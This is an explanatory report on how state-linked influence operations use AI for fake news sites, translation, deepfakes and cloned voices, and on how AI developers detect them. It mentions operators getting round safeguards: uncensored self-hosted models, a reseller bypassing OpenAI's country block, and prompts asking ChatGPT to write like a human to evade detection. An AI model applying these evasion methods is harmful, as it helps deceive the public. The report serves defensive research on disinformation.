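- In a French television interview, Dougan showed a script that restarts Ollama, a program that runs models locally. Dougan also told French media that the network did not rely on commercial services.
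- In February 2025 an article on bayoucity[.]news included a model's remark that its knowledge ended in January 2023.

Together these are strong evidence of self-hosting but weaker evidence for any particular model. Recorded Future named two candidates, dolphin-2.9-llama3-8b and Llama-3-8B-Lexi-Uncensored, largely because they were the most popular uncensored versions. It gave the underlying Meta model's knowledge cutoff as March 2023, which doesn't quite match the leftover remark, although models often get their own cutoff dates wrong.

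The "8b" in the names stands for eight billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. A model of that size can run on a single good graphics card, but it makes more mistakes than the large commercial ones, and removing its refusals can make it worse at following instructions. CopyCop's articles show signs of these problems. The operators wanted output in JSON, a format that publishing software can read, but in one case the model returned a message saying that the text "is not entirely clear" and requesting more context, and the site published it. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and better open models have come out since, so the operators may have fewer such problems now.

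The Washington Post reported in October 2024 that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, helped Dougan obtain a server for generating text and deepfakes (realistic AI-made video or audio of a person). The report drew on documents supplied by a European intelligence service. Viginum thinks a US Treasury sanctions announcement that December corroborates this. Viginum also suggests a possible motive, that Western hosting companies had blocked several of Dougan's older domains around the start of 2024.

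As with Doppelganger, the company claims more in its publicity than in its research. Recorded Future's blog post *Inside the CopyCop Playbook* states without hedging that the network uses self-hosted LLMs to mass-produce deepfakes as well as articles. Llama 3 in this size produces only text, so the operators must have made the videos with another tool.

### Before and after AI on one site

Researchers could identify the date DCWeekly switched to AI, so they could compare the site before and after. For *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues collected the 22,889 articles it published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September the site copied stories word for word, mostly from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and The Gateway Pundit, a far-right American site, and replaced the source's name with its own. From that day the wording was new, but the facts, quotations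 and pictures still matched stories published elsewhere, largely by Fox News and Russian state media. The notice naming GPT-3 also appeared on 20 September.

After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier earlier months. Output had slumped in the two months before the switch, so using those as the baseline would have exaggerated the gain. The operators also seem to have used the model to choose stories. One leftover text contained a score of 75 for a Fox News article about alleged abuses at the US tax agency, with an explanation of why the article was important.

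To measure the range of subjects, Wack and colleagues used a topic model, a statistical method that groups words into topics (28 in this case) and estimates the share p of each article that belongs to each topic. For every article they then calculated the entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is zero if an article keeps to one topic and rises as it covers more. The average increased from 0.29 to 0.45. The researchers read this as a wider range of topics, but entropy mainly measures how mixed a typical article is, so a site could cover many subjects and still have a low average if each article kept to one. They also fitted a separate set of topics to each period, which makes the two averages harder to compare. The change of sources is simpler evidence of a wider range, since the site had moved from a few hyperpartisan outlets to ones that cover much more. AI made this possible because the operators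 no longer needed to find articles that already had the slant they wanted.

The researchers also used a second program to score how clearly each article dealt with a given subject, and compared the scores for June and October. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime, but fell from 0.57 to 0.39 for US domestic news. Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October could have explained the change, but the increases for guns and crime remained after the researchers allowed for mentions of Israel and Ukraine.

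The persuasion test used ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period. Each of the 880 American adults who took part saw articles from only one period and rated how far they agreed with the article's main claim and how credible the website seemed. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the site seemed equally credible in both periods.

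The study is good evidence that AI let one site publish more without an obvious loss of quality. It can't show that AI caused the whole increase, because the sources changed at the same time and the operators may also have had more money or staff. It also doesn't show how AI compares with Russian staff writing in English, because the older articles were stolen from professional partisans. Finally, participants rated the articles in a survey, where they had agreed to read them, while someone who came across DCWeekly online might have stopped reading after a sentence.

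### Translation, comments and building sites

The leftover text in CopyCop's articles is also the best evidence of AI translation, since it appears at the end of English articles based on Russian and French ones. In 2025 the network opened sites in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, three languages it had not used before, for an invented fact-checking organisation called Truefact. Recorded Future sees this as an example of what language models offer such networks, and the operators seem unlikely to have hired Swahili writers for a site with no known readers. Leftover Russian button labels on Doppelganger's sister sites suggest that it used ordinary translation software.

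AI use is hardest to judge in comments, because they are too short for a detector and an operator who pastes them one at a time is likely to notice a stray remark from the model. Viginum cites a NewsGuard finding that at least 194 fake users had posted Storm-1516's claims below articles on sites such as the Daily Mail and Breitbart. A person could have written all of these comments without AI. AI developers' logs are more useful here because they record the requests made to the model.

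Operators use AI for the surface details of the sites they build. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) describes more than 120 new websites with AI-generated branding and profiles of journalists who do not exist. The operators registered the sites within three days in May 2024. They built the pages from ready-made templates for the publishing software WordPress, and in 2025 some of the Truefact sites still carried the template's sample title, "The World Times". A cloned news site needs even less AI, because the operators can copy the logo and reporters' names from the real newspaper.

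### Images and video

Image generators are useful for stories that need a picture of an event that never happened. Arda Büyükkaya, an analyst at the security company EclecticIQ, described AI images that the Storm-1516 network made after European leaders visited Kyiv in May 2025, including some that falsely linked Emmanuel Macron to cocaine. EclecticIQ based this on its own analysis, and the images could have come from any of several tools.

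According to Viginum, Storm-1516 was using AI-made voices and faces by February 2024. Until then, the campaign's supposed whistle-blowers had often been actors with hidden faces, and AI let the operators show a face. In October 2024 they published a video in which an AI-made likeness of Matthew Metro, a real former pupil at the school where Tim Walz had taught, accused Walz, then the Democratic candidate for US vice-president, of sexual assault. Viginum thinks the operators may have built the likeness from photographs on Metro's social media accounts. In August 2024, a CopyCop site published three audio files of an invented phone call between Barack Obama and a former adviser, David Axelrod.

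In more than half of the 77 operations, however, Viginum believes the operators recruited people to read a voice-over or play a part. Fact-checkers identified a supposed Cartier saleswoman in New York as a student who had lived in St Petersburg. The same French-speaking man appeared in three operations, and many of the amateur actors in the French and English videos had strong Eastern European accents. The operators also forged documents with ordinary editing, including an invoice that appeared to show Zelensky's wife buying a Bugatti for €4.5 million.

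The balance may have shifted since then. Microsoft recorded more than 1,000 artificially generated videos for Storm-1516 in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks*. This figure isn't directly comparable with Viginum's 77, because it counts videos and one operation can use many. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) notes that the US Treasury has sanctioned a Moscow think tank, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, for directing and subsidising deepfakes about candidates in the 2024 US election.

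The EU's diplomatic service found AI-generated text, synthetic audio or manipulated video in 27 percent of the 540 foreign influence incidents it analysed in 2025, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet. The figure covers every country, and only 29 percent of the incidents were attributed to Russia. It is also likely too low, since investigators can't count AI use they don't notice.

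### Cloned voices

Voice-cloning software learns from recordings of a person and can then read out any text in that person's voice. Broadcasters are easy targets because they publish hours of their reporters' speech. Paternoster and Thomas (2026), in *Euronews journalists' voices stolen in fake anti-Ukraine videos*, found the January clips on a pro-Russian Telegram channel. One was the clip about the Crans-Montana fire, and another blamed Ukrainian refugees for a shortage of pension money. The Ukrainian fact-checking site StopFake found that at least three anonymous Telegram channels had launched these clips between 12 and 16 January, along with fakes in the names of Reuters, Le Figaro and others.

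There is strong evidence that the voices are fake, since Euronews can ask its reporters whether they recorded the words. Whether AI produced them is more a matter of judgement, because an editor can also splice real recordings together. Euronews described the voice-overs as AI-generated, which is the most plausible explanation for whole reports on events that the journalists never covered.

In July 2026, a fake edition of Euronews's programme *Europe Today* claimed that $11 million had gone to Zelensky's parents. Novaknown describes its voice as AI-generated, though it may not be a clone of a particular reporter's voice. Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation attributed the clip to Matryoshka, which is plausible given the operation's methods. In February, Euronews (2026) had reported on deepfakes of celebrities talking about Zelensky, which at least ten accounts shared and which used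 tactics similar to Matryoshka's. Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, a reprinted press article, links the growth in Matryoshka's output to free AI tools.

Paid tools are cheap too. Guillaume Kuster, founder of CheckFirst, a Finnish company that tracks influence operations, told Euronews that some voice generators cost $10 or $12 a month. But he also described most influence work as "very manual" and compared the companies behind it to PR firms. People still have to think of the story, put the logo on the clip and post it from accounts that platforms haven't closed.

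## What have AI developers reported?

OpenAI has published the most detailed accounts of people who used an AI model while working for these operations. It has exposed 30 influence operations in two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Those that ran news brands used invented outlets, and their users mostly wanted comments, articles, translations and edits from the model. No developer is known to have reported a customer using its model to copy a real newspaper's page.

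### Doppelganger's ChatGPT accounts

OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (May 2024) covers five operations that the company had disrupted over three months, including Doppelganger. OpenAI banned four account clusters (groups of accounts that investigators think the same people run) and linked them to people working for the operation. The clusters behaved so differently that OpenAI thought they probably belonged to separate teams. That fits the Social Design Agency's staffing plan for Israel, which had separate units for production, translation and distribution.

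The first cluster wrote short comments in English, French, German, Italian and Polish, which fake accounts posted on X and the meme-sharing site 9GAG. The 9GAG accounts had profile pictures of cats or celebrities and posted in channels about pets, sport and dating. They took their memes and videos from elsewhere, and some of the memes were years old. One account posted news footage from Gaza in a channel about motor vehicles, with a ChatGPT comment about Ukraine and the US border above it. After each post, three to five other accounts replied with something like "lol" or "hahaha". Most of these accounts were created on the same day and never engaged with anyone else's posts, and real users often called them bots.

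On X, a typical account posted once or twice and then stopped. Its comments linked to unrelated addresses such as solarpanelfor[.]sale, which redirected readers to Doppelganger's websites. The operators geofenced the sites but made a mistake in the settings, so some English, German and Polish articles opened only for visitors in France.

OpenAI does not offer its models in Russia. The first cluster got around this by using a reseller, linked to companies in Russia and the Czech Republic, that gave people in Russia access to the models. OpenAI cut off the reseller's API access. This probably affected the reseller's other customers in Russia too, but OpenAI did not say how many there were.

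The other three clusters worked on articles:

- The second translated articles from Russian into English and French. Many of them then appeared on rrn[.]media, the address that RRN's operators had leased after Viginum exposed the previous one. The cluster also wrote short comments to promote the articles on social media.
- The third wrote, proofread and corrected French articles for franceeteu[.]today.
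- The fourth took articles from a German site, grenzezank[.]com, and turned them into short posts for a Facebook group and page of the same name.

The second cluster is the best evidence that Doppelganger used AI for its articles. OpenAI had the Russian originals, the requests and the published translations, so it did not need an AI-text detector, which Recorded Future had relied on for Election Watch. But these translations went to RRN, whereas the agency had paid suppliers to translate articles for the fake Washington Post. The agency may have kept paid translators for pages that had to pass as American newspapers and used ChatGPT where quality mattered less, though no published document confirms this.

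Users in the Doppelganger clusters also asked for cartoons of prominent European politicians and critics of Russia, but OpenAI's models refused. The fake Washington Post carried an AI-generated picture of Joe Biden, so the operators evidently had another source for such images.

The posts did badly on both 9GAG and X. On 9GAG, a typical post received five to ten upvotes, mainly from the operation's own accounts, and between 15 and 200 downvotes. The Gaza video got 11 upvotes and 93 downvotes. On X, a typical post had about 1,000 shares but no likes or replies, though one post got three replies, all calling it a fake. Real readers who share a post usually like it too, so OpenAI concluded that most of the sharing was probably fake.

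OpenAI put this activity in Category 2 of the Breakout Scale because it ran on several platforms without reaching real audiences on any of them. The rating covers only the posts and articles that involved OpenAI's models and does not measure how many people read the cloned sites. Ben Nimmo, who wrote the report, told NPR that AI helps such operations produce more and translate better but does not solve their main problem, distribution (Michigan Public, 2024).

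### Has anyone used a model to clone a newspaper?

All three websites OpenAI named in the Doppelganger case were invented outlets. The links on X may also have led to clones, but the example OpenAI published led to RRN. This roughly fits the timing, since the operation had largely moved from clones to invented outlets by early 2024, and OpenAI caught these users that spring.

A developer might also never see a clone being made because copying a page does not require a model. Even if an operator did use one, the request would look harmless, since any web designer might ask for a page with three columns and a red logo. In its October 2025 threat report, OpenAI described a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context, such as translating texts, modifying code and creating a website. The lack of reports is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has used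 a model to clone a news site.

The closest thing to a cloned website in OpenAI's reports comes from a fraud case. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers, probably in Cambodia, who posed as lawyers and offered to recover money that people had lost in earlier scams. One website linked to the scam imitated the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The scammers used ChatGPT for advertisements, messages to victims and a fake New York bar association card, but OpenAI did not report that they used it to build the website.

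### Invented news brands, 2024 to 2025

Storm-2035 is Microsoft's name for an Iranian operation aimed at American voters before the 2024 election. In August 2024, a week after Microsoft described it publicly, OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts working for it. The users wrote long articles for five websites, some posing as conservative news outlets and others as progressive ones. They also wrote short comments in English and Spanish for about a dozen accounts on X and one on Instagram. Few people liked or shared the posts, and OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category 2.

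In October 2024, OpenAI first reported Stop News, an operation from Russia that posed as news outlets on websites and social media, writing in English and French for readers in West Africa and Britain. It relied unusually heavily on images, many of them cartoon-like and made with DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. According to OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), which covers the operators' return a year later, the operation looked like the work of a marketing company.

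OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes a Russian-origin operation that wrote in German about Germany's 2025 federal election. OpenAI called it Helgoland Bite, after the Telegram channel Nachhall von Helgoland ("Echo of Helgoland"), which described itself as independent, locally run German news. The channel had only 1,755 subscribers, but a German site in the Pravda network, a group of websites that French investigators had linked to Moscow, regularly republished its posts word for word. An X account with more than 27,000 followers also posted the operation's texts supporting the far-right party AfD.

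The operators asked for contact details of German opposition activists and bloggers, and for German translations of short Russian messages about posting times and payments. The messages about payments suggest that somebody was paying German speakers to take part, but OpenAI did not draw that conclusion. It put the operation at the upper end of Category 2.

The same report shows that Chinese operations also invent news brands, with different aims. Users in one cluster, which OpenAI called Sneer Review, made names and profile pictures for two Facebook pages that posed as news outlets. Neither page had any followers. Another cluster wrote posts and biographies for supposed journalists at Focus Lens News, supposedly an independent European outlet. The users described Focus Lens News as a cover for collecting intelligence, a purpose that depends little on audience size, and they translated offers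 of $2,000 an hour for interviews about US economic policy.

### No Bell and the move into real outlets

Until 2025, the operations mostly published on sites and accounts they controlled. The February 2026 report that covers Cambodian scammers describes two operations that also got articles onto real news websites.

OpenAI investigated the No Bell operation after a tip from Meta and banned one ChatGPT account, probably run from Russia. The user wrote in English but sometimes pasted in Russian edits and instructions, which they said came from their manager. Some of the output went to Facebook pages that posed as news outlets in South Africa, Ghana, Kenya and Angola. One of these, Kenya Watchtower, was originally called "Farmtown5", so the operators had probably bought it. The operation's name comes from an article that called for Angola's president to win the Nobel Peace Prize. The user said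 the article was meant to annoy Donald Trump's team.

The longer articles appeared on African news sites, many under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen in Norway. OpenAI found no trace of him in the university's library or in Norway's national research database, and his photograph matched the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. OpenAI did find his name on 53 articles online, including one in South Africa's Sunday Independent. The user asked ChatGPT to avoid em-dashes and to write like a human journalist. On a Ghanaian site, someone had deleted the em-dashes from one article without replacing them, which left a garbled sentence.

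The No Bell operation's own pages reached few people. One had about 3,000 followers, and three new ones had almost none. OpenAI still rated the operation at the low end of Category 4, the level for stories that reach mainstream media, because of the articles on African news sites.

The other operation, Trolling Stone, defended Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian accused of leading a cult, after his arrest in Argentina. The operators ran six Facebook pages that posed as Argentine news outlets. They filled the pages with short general news stories from ChatGPT, much as CopyCop fills its websites, and mixed in articles about Rudnev. One page, El Horizonte, gave an editorial address in Argentina, but Facebook listed its managers as being in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan. This operation also received a low Category 4 rating because regional news sites in Argentina published some of the articles about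 Rudnev.

### The International Burke Institute

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) reports that the company banned a cluster of accounts that had been promoting the International Burke Institute (IBI) from Russia. The institute calls itself an expert community based in Israel. Its website claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts, and published a "sovereignty index" that treated Russia favourably and Western countries badly.

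The IBI looks like a think tank, but its operators filled a fake site with real material, a method familiar from cloned news sites. OpenAI checked 36 articles credited to the institute's experts and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere. One was a Migration Policy Institute article on migration that Kate Hooper had co-written. The IBI credited it to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food chemistry, and used her photograph. Whoever assembled the site had apparently confused the two names.

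ChatGPT produced none of the articles. One about German politics contained the phrase "the Svetofor coalition", from the Russian word for traffic light, which suggests that someone had machine-translated a Russian text. The operators used ChatGPT for posts on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram that linked to the site, and told it to remove any sign that the writer was Russian.

One user also made logos for a dozen Telegram channels about Germany, the US, France, Poland and Turkey. One channel, American Observer, posed as a US outlet and promised readers "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". The channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, far more than the institute's own accounts. OpenAI rated the campaign at the low end of Category 3.

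This case has had more outside checking than most. Quiroz-Gutierrez of Fortune reported in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (2026) that researchers on the institute's list said the affiliation was false. The institute has denied OpenAI's account. OpenAI found signs that a handful of real people in Israel had represented the IBI at conferences and in article submissions, but said it could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

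### The October 2026 report

OpenAI published another report on 8 October 2026, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. It covers one Russian and one Iranian operation, and neither ran a news site of its own.

The Russian operation Dark Clark used an invented woman called Mia Clark to control the Social Research Center in Latin America, which claimed to study relations between India and the region. The centre hired local researchers, who apparently did not know that their employer was Russian. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that the centre produced more than 60 articles, many of them original research.

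The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. They also had it write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, as Antoniuk reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes one of the operation's fake recordings, in which a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government had to issue a denial.

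OpenAI rated Dark Clark Category 5, the highest rating it has given, partly because of an episode in Peru. The operators reported that they had emailed schools in the name of Lima's education authority and told them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. Stories about the events appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and a Polish member of the European Parliament reacted. But the operators also claimed credit for things they had nothing to do with, and OpenAI warned that their reports could not be taken at face value. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI mostly did not see its models producing the campaign's material, so the rating does not measure what AI achieved.

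The Iranian operation, Bogus Bylines, posed as seven invented journalists to offer articles about the US-Iran war to real publications. It used ChatGPT to polish the articles and draft the emails to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 of the articles at about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers. OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the operation's social media comments, which few people noticed, Category 2.

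An article can appear under a real outlet's logo without an editor having accepted it, as in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) identifies that section and the British-based Middle East Monitor as two of the outlets where articles were placed. Daily Kos told NPR that the section is separate from its staff reports, and a disclaimer on the site warns that staff do not review community posts before publication.

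Even so, OpenAI's ratings rose from Category 2 for Doppelganger to Categories 4 and 5 for operations that worked through real outlets. This suggests that operators can place articles in real newspapers instead of cloning them, which leaves no copycat domain for a court to seize. The higher ratings do not show that influence operations in general have become more effective, because OpenAI chooses which cases to publish.

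### What other developers publish

In its June 2025 report, OpenAI welcomed recent threat reports by Google and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Both reports cover influence operations but give less detail about fake news sites.

Google's January 2025 report describes, largely by country, how state-backed groups used its Gemini models. Iranian groups accounted for three quarters of the use by influence operations. They and others used Gemini to do research, translate, draft text and invent personas. The report identifies common tasks but, unlike with RRN, readers can seldom trace a request to a particular published page.

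Anthropic's spring 2025 report focuses on a commercial service that ran political personas on social media for several clients. The operators used Claude to write the personas' comments and to decide when an account should comment on, like or share someone else's post. The operation involved no news sites, but letting a model make these decisions went further than anything in OpenAI's Doppelganger case.

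Microsoft and Meta mainly report what operations do in public or on the two companies' platforms. Microsoft named Storm-2035 and counted Storm-1516's AI videos. Meta named the companies behind Doppelganger, listed their domains and removed No Bell's pages. These reports are often more useful for tracing a fake news site than reports on how people use a developer's AI models, but they do not show what people ask Microsoft's or Meta's AI assistants to do.

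No developer can produce such a report on self-hosted models like those CopyCop appears to use. Developers' threat reports can therefore hardly cover CopyCop, which probably publishes more AI-written news than any other operation.

The table lists the main cases.

| Date | Developer | Operation | Kind of site or front | What the model was used for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Doppelganger (Russia) | Invented outlets | Comments, translation, editing, Facebook posts |
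| August 2024 | OpenAI | Storm-2035 (Iran) | Invented outlets | Articles, comments |
| October 2024 | OpenAI | Stop News (Russia) | Invented outlets | Articles, images |
| January 2025 | Google | Several, mostly Iranian | Various | Research, drafting, translation, personas |
| Spring 2025 | Anthropic | A commercial service with several clients | None; social media personas | Comments, deciding when accounts should act |
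| June 2025 | OpenAI | Helgoland Bite (Russia) | Telegram channel posing as local news | Short articles, comments, translation |
| June 2025 | OpenAI | Focus Lens News (China) | Invented outlet used to approach sources | Posts, biographies, translation |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Trolling Stone (several countries) | Facebook pages posing as news outlets | Articles, translation, comments |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | No Bell (Russia) | Facebook pages posing as news outlets; real African sites | Articles, posts |
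| August 2026 | OpenAI | International Burke Institute (Russia) | Fake think tank, Telegram channels | Posts, replies, logos |
| October 2026 | OpenAI, via Antoniuk | Dark Clark (Russia) | Front research centre | Internal reports, forged documents, audio scripts |
| October 2026 | OpenAI, via Antoniuk | Bogus Bylines (Iran) | Invented journalists in real outlets | Editing, emails to editors, comments |

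OpenAI also reported in June 2026 on two clusters of accounts, probably from China, that tried to influence American debates about technology policy. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes one cluster that made comments and images blaming data centres for high electricity prices.

### What the reports leave out

OpenAI seldom says how many accounts it has banned. An exception is No Bell, for which it reported a single account. It reported banning "four clusters" for Doppelganger and "a small number" for the Chinese operation Spamouflage, and has not explained why it doesn't give exact numbers. People outside the company can't tell how many users the Doppelganger ban removed.

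OpenAI did not say how many comments or articles the Doppelganger users produced, so the share of the operation's output that came from ChatGPT is unknown. It did report a count in the Sneer Review case, where it found 220 generated comments for a TikTok video that displayed 199 comments, and concluded that most of the visible discussion was fake.

**Detection methods.** The May 2024 report mentions investigators, AI tools and information from other companies, but not what first drew attention to the accounts. The trade news site Dark Reading asked OpenAI exactly how it stops such users, but had received no reply when it published *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. A full description would also help the operators, which is likely why OpenAI did not give one.

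**Wrongly banned users.** The case studies do not give the number of users banned by mistake or the number who appealed, so the error rate is unknown. OpenAI knows the risk exists, because its October 2025 report set the goal of stopping abuse without disrupting "the work of everyday users". A Russian journalist in exile who translates articles about Ukraine through a VPN (a service that hides a user's location) could look much like one of Doppelganger's translators.

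OpenAI publishes screenshots of posts and says that they match text from its models, but it rarely prints the prompts. A reader can check that the post exists and that the link led to RRN, but has to trust OpenAI about the match. OpenAI also publishes some domain names so that outside researchers can investigate further. It did not name the publications that had run the Iranian articles, so reporters had to identify them.

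In the summary accompanying its May 2024 report, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, OpenAI acknowledged that it does not always know how people distribute its models' output. It also has a commercial interest in its finding that the models had not meaningfully increased the operations' reach. The figures from 9GAG and X support that finding for Doppelganger, and anyone could have checked them at the time. No such check is possible for text that OpenAI could not find online.

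Each developer sees only the part of an operation that uses its own models, and some operations also use other companies' models. The user behind the No Bell operation asked ChatGPT to write prompts for Gemini, and the Stop News operation made videos with other companies' tools. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

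Outside researchers sometimes find information that the developers have not published. Lautman reports that in July 2026 the research group All Eyes on Wagner found subscription invoices showing that Politology, a Russian influence network with roots in the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's organisation, had paid for ChatGPT and Claude. The invoices were connected to a man who coordinated the network's work in the Central African Republic. Dark Clark's operators had repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology, but OpenAI could not establish that Dark Clark and Politology were the same organisation, and the invoices do not establish it either.

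## How are the accounts and the sites detected?

AI developers find hostile accounts by studying how their customers behave. Outside researchers find fake sites through domain names, servers and page code. Each group sees only part of an operation. OpenAI could read what Doppelganger's translators typed into ChatGPT but had to search the web for the published articles, while Qurium could open the cloned pages but couldn't tell who had written them.

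### What a developer can see

A developer has a customer's prompts, uploaded files and registration details, along with the model's outputs. It also has the time of each request and the internet address it came from, which usually reveals the country unless the customer uses a VPN. API customers can be harder to identify because their software may pass on requests from other people. When a customer buys access through a reseller, as with one of the Doppelganger clusters, the developer may have payment details only for the reseller.

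According to OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), operators mostly use its models in an intermediate phase, after they get email addresses and social media accounts but before they publish anything. Email providers see the earlier phase, and social media platforms see the later one. Once a customer copies a text out of ChatGPT, OpenAI can't see whether it is published on a fake news site, sent in an email or never used.

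This blind spot has led to at least one wrong rating. In October 2024 OpenAI put the Russian operation Stop News in Category 3 of the Breakout Scale, largely because a school in Wales, a church in Yorkshire and other organisations had apparently announced partnerships with its invented outlets. Viginum and other researchers later found that the operators had probably exploited flaws in these organisations' websites to add the announcements. OpenAI lowered the operation to Category 2 a year after the first rating.

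Some operators, however, give the model information that outsiders could not learn. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that revealed the operation's security concerns. They also asked for code to automate logins on several social media platforms. Such a request is more suspicious than a request for a translation, though advertising agencies make similar ones.

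### From a first lead to a group of accounts

An investigation starts with a reason to look closely at one account, often a tip or another company's public report. OpenAI began its Stop News investigation after reading a list of indicators from Meta, and it looked for Storm-2035's accounts after Microsoft had exposed some of the operation's websites. OpenAI found a third operation, A2Z, through an internal investigation, and nobody had reported on it before. A2Z's fake accounts mainly praised the government of Azerbaijan.

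One account seldom proves much, so analysts look for others with the same traits. The best link is a registration detail that turns up in two places. In a hacking case from its October 2025 report, OpenAI found a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. Shared servers can also link accounts. After hackers emailed malware to OpenAI employees in 2024, the company studied the servers behind the emails and found a cluster of ChatGPT accounts using the same ones.

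Working hours and language are weaker evidence. In February 2026, OpenAI described users who wrote emails for a consulting firm supposedly based in Hong Kong. They typed in the simplified characters used in mainland China rather than the traditional ones normally used in Hong Kong. They were mostly active during mainland business hours and used VPNs. Many innocent customers share each of these traits, so the case for a link depends on the combination.

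Connection data was little help in linking the users behind Trolling Stone, the campaign defending the alleged cult leader Konstantin Rudnev, because they were spread across several countries and typed in different languages. Their work linked them instead. A user in Pakistan gave ChatGPT instructions they had received for running the campaign, which required each fake account to post 20 times a day. A Russian-speaking user asked for an English translation of another set of instructions, apparently meant for a colleague of the user in Pakistan.

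### Matching generated text to public posts

Analysts then search the internet for the text the accounts generated. Two people rarely write the same long sentence by chance, so an exact match is strong evidence that a post came from the model.

One match can also connect accounts that look unrelated. A user in an operation that OpenAI called Fish Food asked for seven tweets in a single prompt. Investigators found six of them on X, posted by six different accounts. The operation was linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian brand on Telegram and X, but none of the accounts that posted the user's comments declared a connection to it. OpenAI could not confirm how the text got from the user to the accounts.

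Small differences between the generated text and the published version show what happened to the text before publication. Stop News used ChatGPT to write a French video script, and a caption in the finished video had "ces" where ChatGPT's translation had "ses". The two words sound alike, so OpenAI inferred that a person or program had transcribed the caption from the audio and that nobody with good French had checked it.

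Developers can also use these records to prove that a model did *not* write something. In 2024 a post on X seemed to show that a Russian propaganda account had stopped working because its owners hadn't paid for ChatGPT, and thousands of people shared the story. OpenAI's investigator Ben Nimmo explained in Axios' *OpenAI report details election interference efforts, hoaxes* (2024) that the company's models had not produced the post. The person behind the account had used them for other replies, mostly to pick arguments about subjects like fantasy games, motorcycles and whether the earth is flat. Outsiders could show that the post looked odd, but only OpenAI could check it against what the account had generated.

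Pictures need a different method because social media platforms compress and resize them. OpenAI checked pictures from Storm-2035's posts with a classifier that recognises images from its generator DALL·E 3. The classifier identified them as coming from another source.

Matching fails when operators rewrite the text heavily or send it privately. It also misses work that people produced themselves. Antoniuk reported that such work appeared to make up much of what Dark Clark's front organisation published.

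### Deciding who is behind the accounts

Software can show that 12 accounts belong together, but people have to judge who runs them. OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025), a recorded conversation with Nimmo, uses Stop News as an example. The operation's attacks on Ukraine and praise for Russia's role in Africa suggested that the Russian state ran it, but the same users also wrote advertisements for small companies in north-western Russia and for unlicensed online gambling. Nimmo thinks a PR firm with several clients is a better explanation, since a state agency would have little reason to write those advertisements. The Kremlin could still be one of the clients.

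OpenAI sometimes declines to name a culprit. One cluster of Korean-speaking users resembled North Korean hackers in language, time zone and interests, but the company said it could not make the attribution independently. In another case, an X account posted a cartoon of Donald Trump made with ChatGPT, along with images that an earlier Chinese operation had used. OpenAI did not consider this enough to link the two operations conclusively, since anyone can copy an image.

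Clues can also stop working. Around 2018, operators began to use AI-generated faces as profile pictures, which investigators could no longer trace to a stolen photograph. This worried investigators for about a week, until they noticed that the generator always put the eyes in the same place. A colleague of Nimmo's then built a tool to find such faces automatically. For a few months in late 2023, searching social media for "as an AI language model" was a good way to find fake accounts, until real people began posting the phrase as a joke. Operators who delete em-dashes, as in the No Bell case, can leave garbled sentences that are also a clue. Nimmo described this as replacing one signal with another.

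### How models help the analysts

An analyst who finds 40 suspicious accounts may have to read thousands of conversations in languages they don't know. OpenAI's investigators use ChatGPT to translate, sort and summarise them. In May 2024 OpenAI said its tools had cut investigations from weeks or months to days. In October 2024 it reported that the tools had cut some analysis steps from days to minutes, and Nimmo told Axios that AI had helped to discover some of the operations.

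OpenAI has not explained how it measured the savings. The first figure covers whole investigations, while the second covers only some steps. Faster translation doesn't shorten the time needed to decide whether a Russian PR firm works for the state, and OpenAI wrote that the process still needed "intensive human judgment and expertise".

Anthropic built a system called Clio for a related problem. A developer may not know what to look for, and having staff read millions of private conversations would be slow and intrusive. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described the system in *Clio* (2024). It works in five steps:

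1. A model reads each conversation and notes a few features, such as its topic and language.
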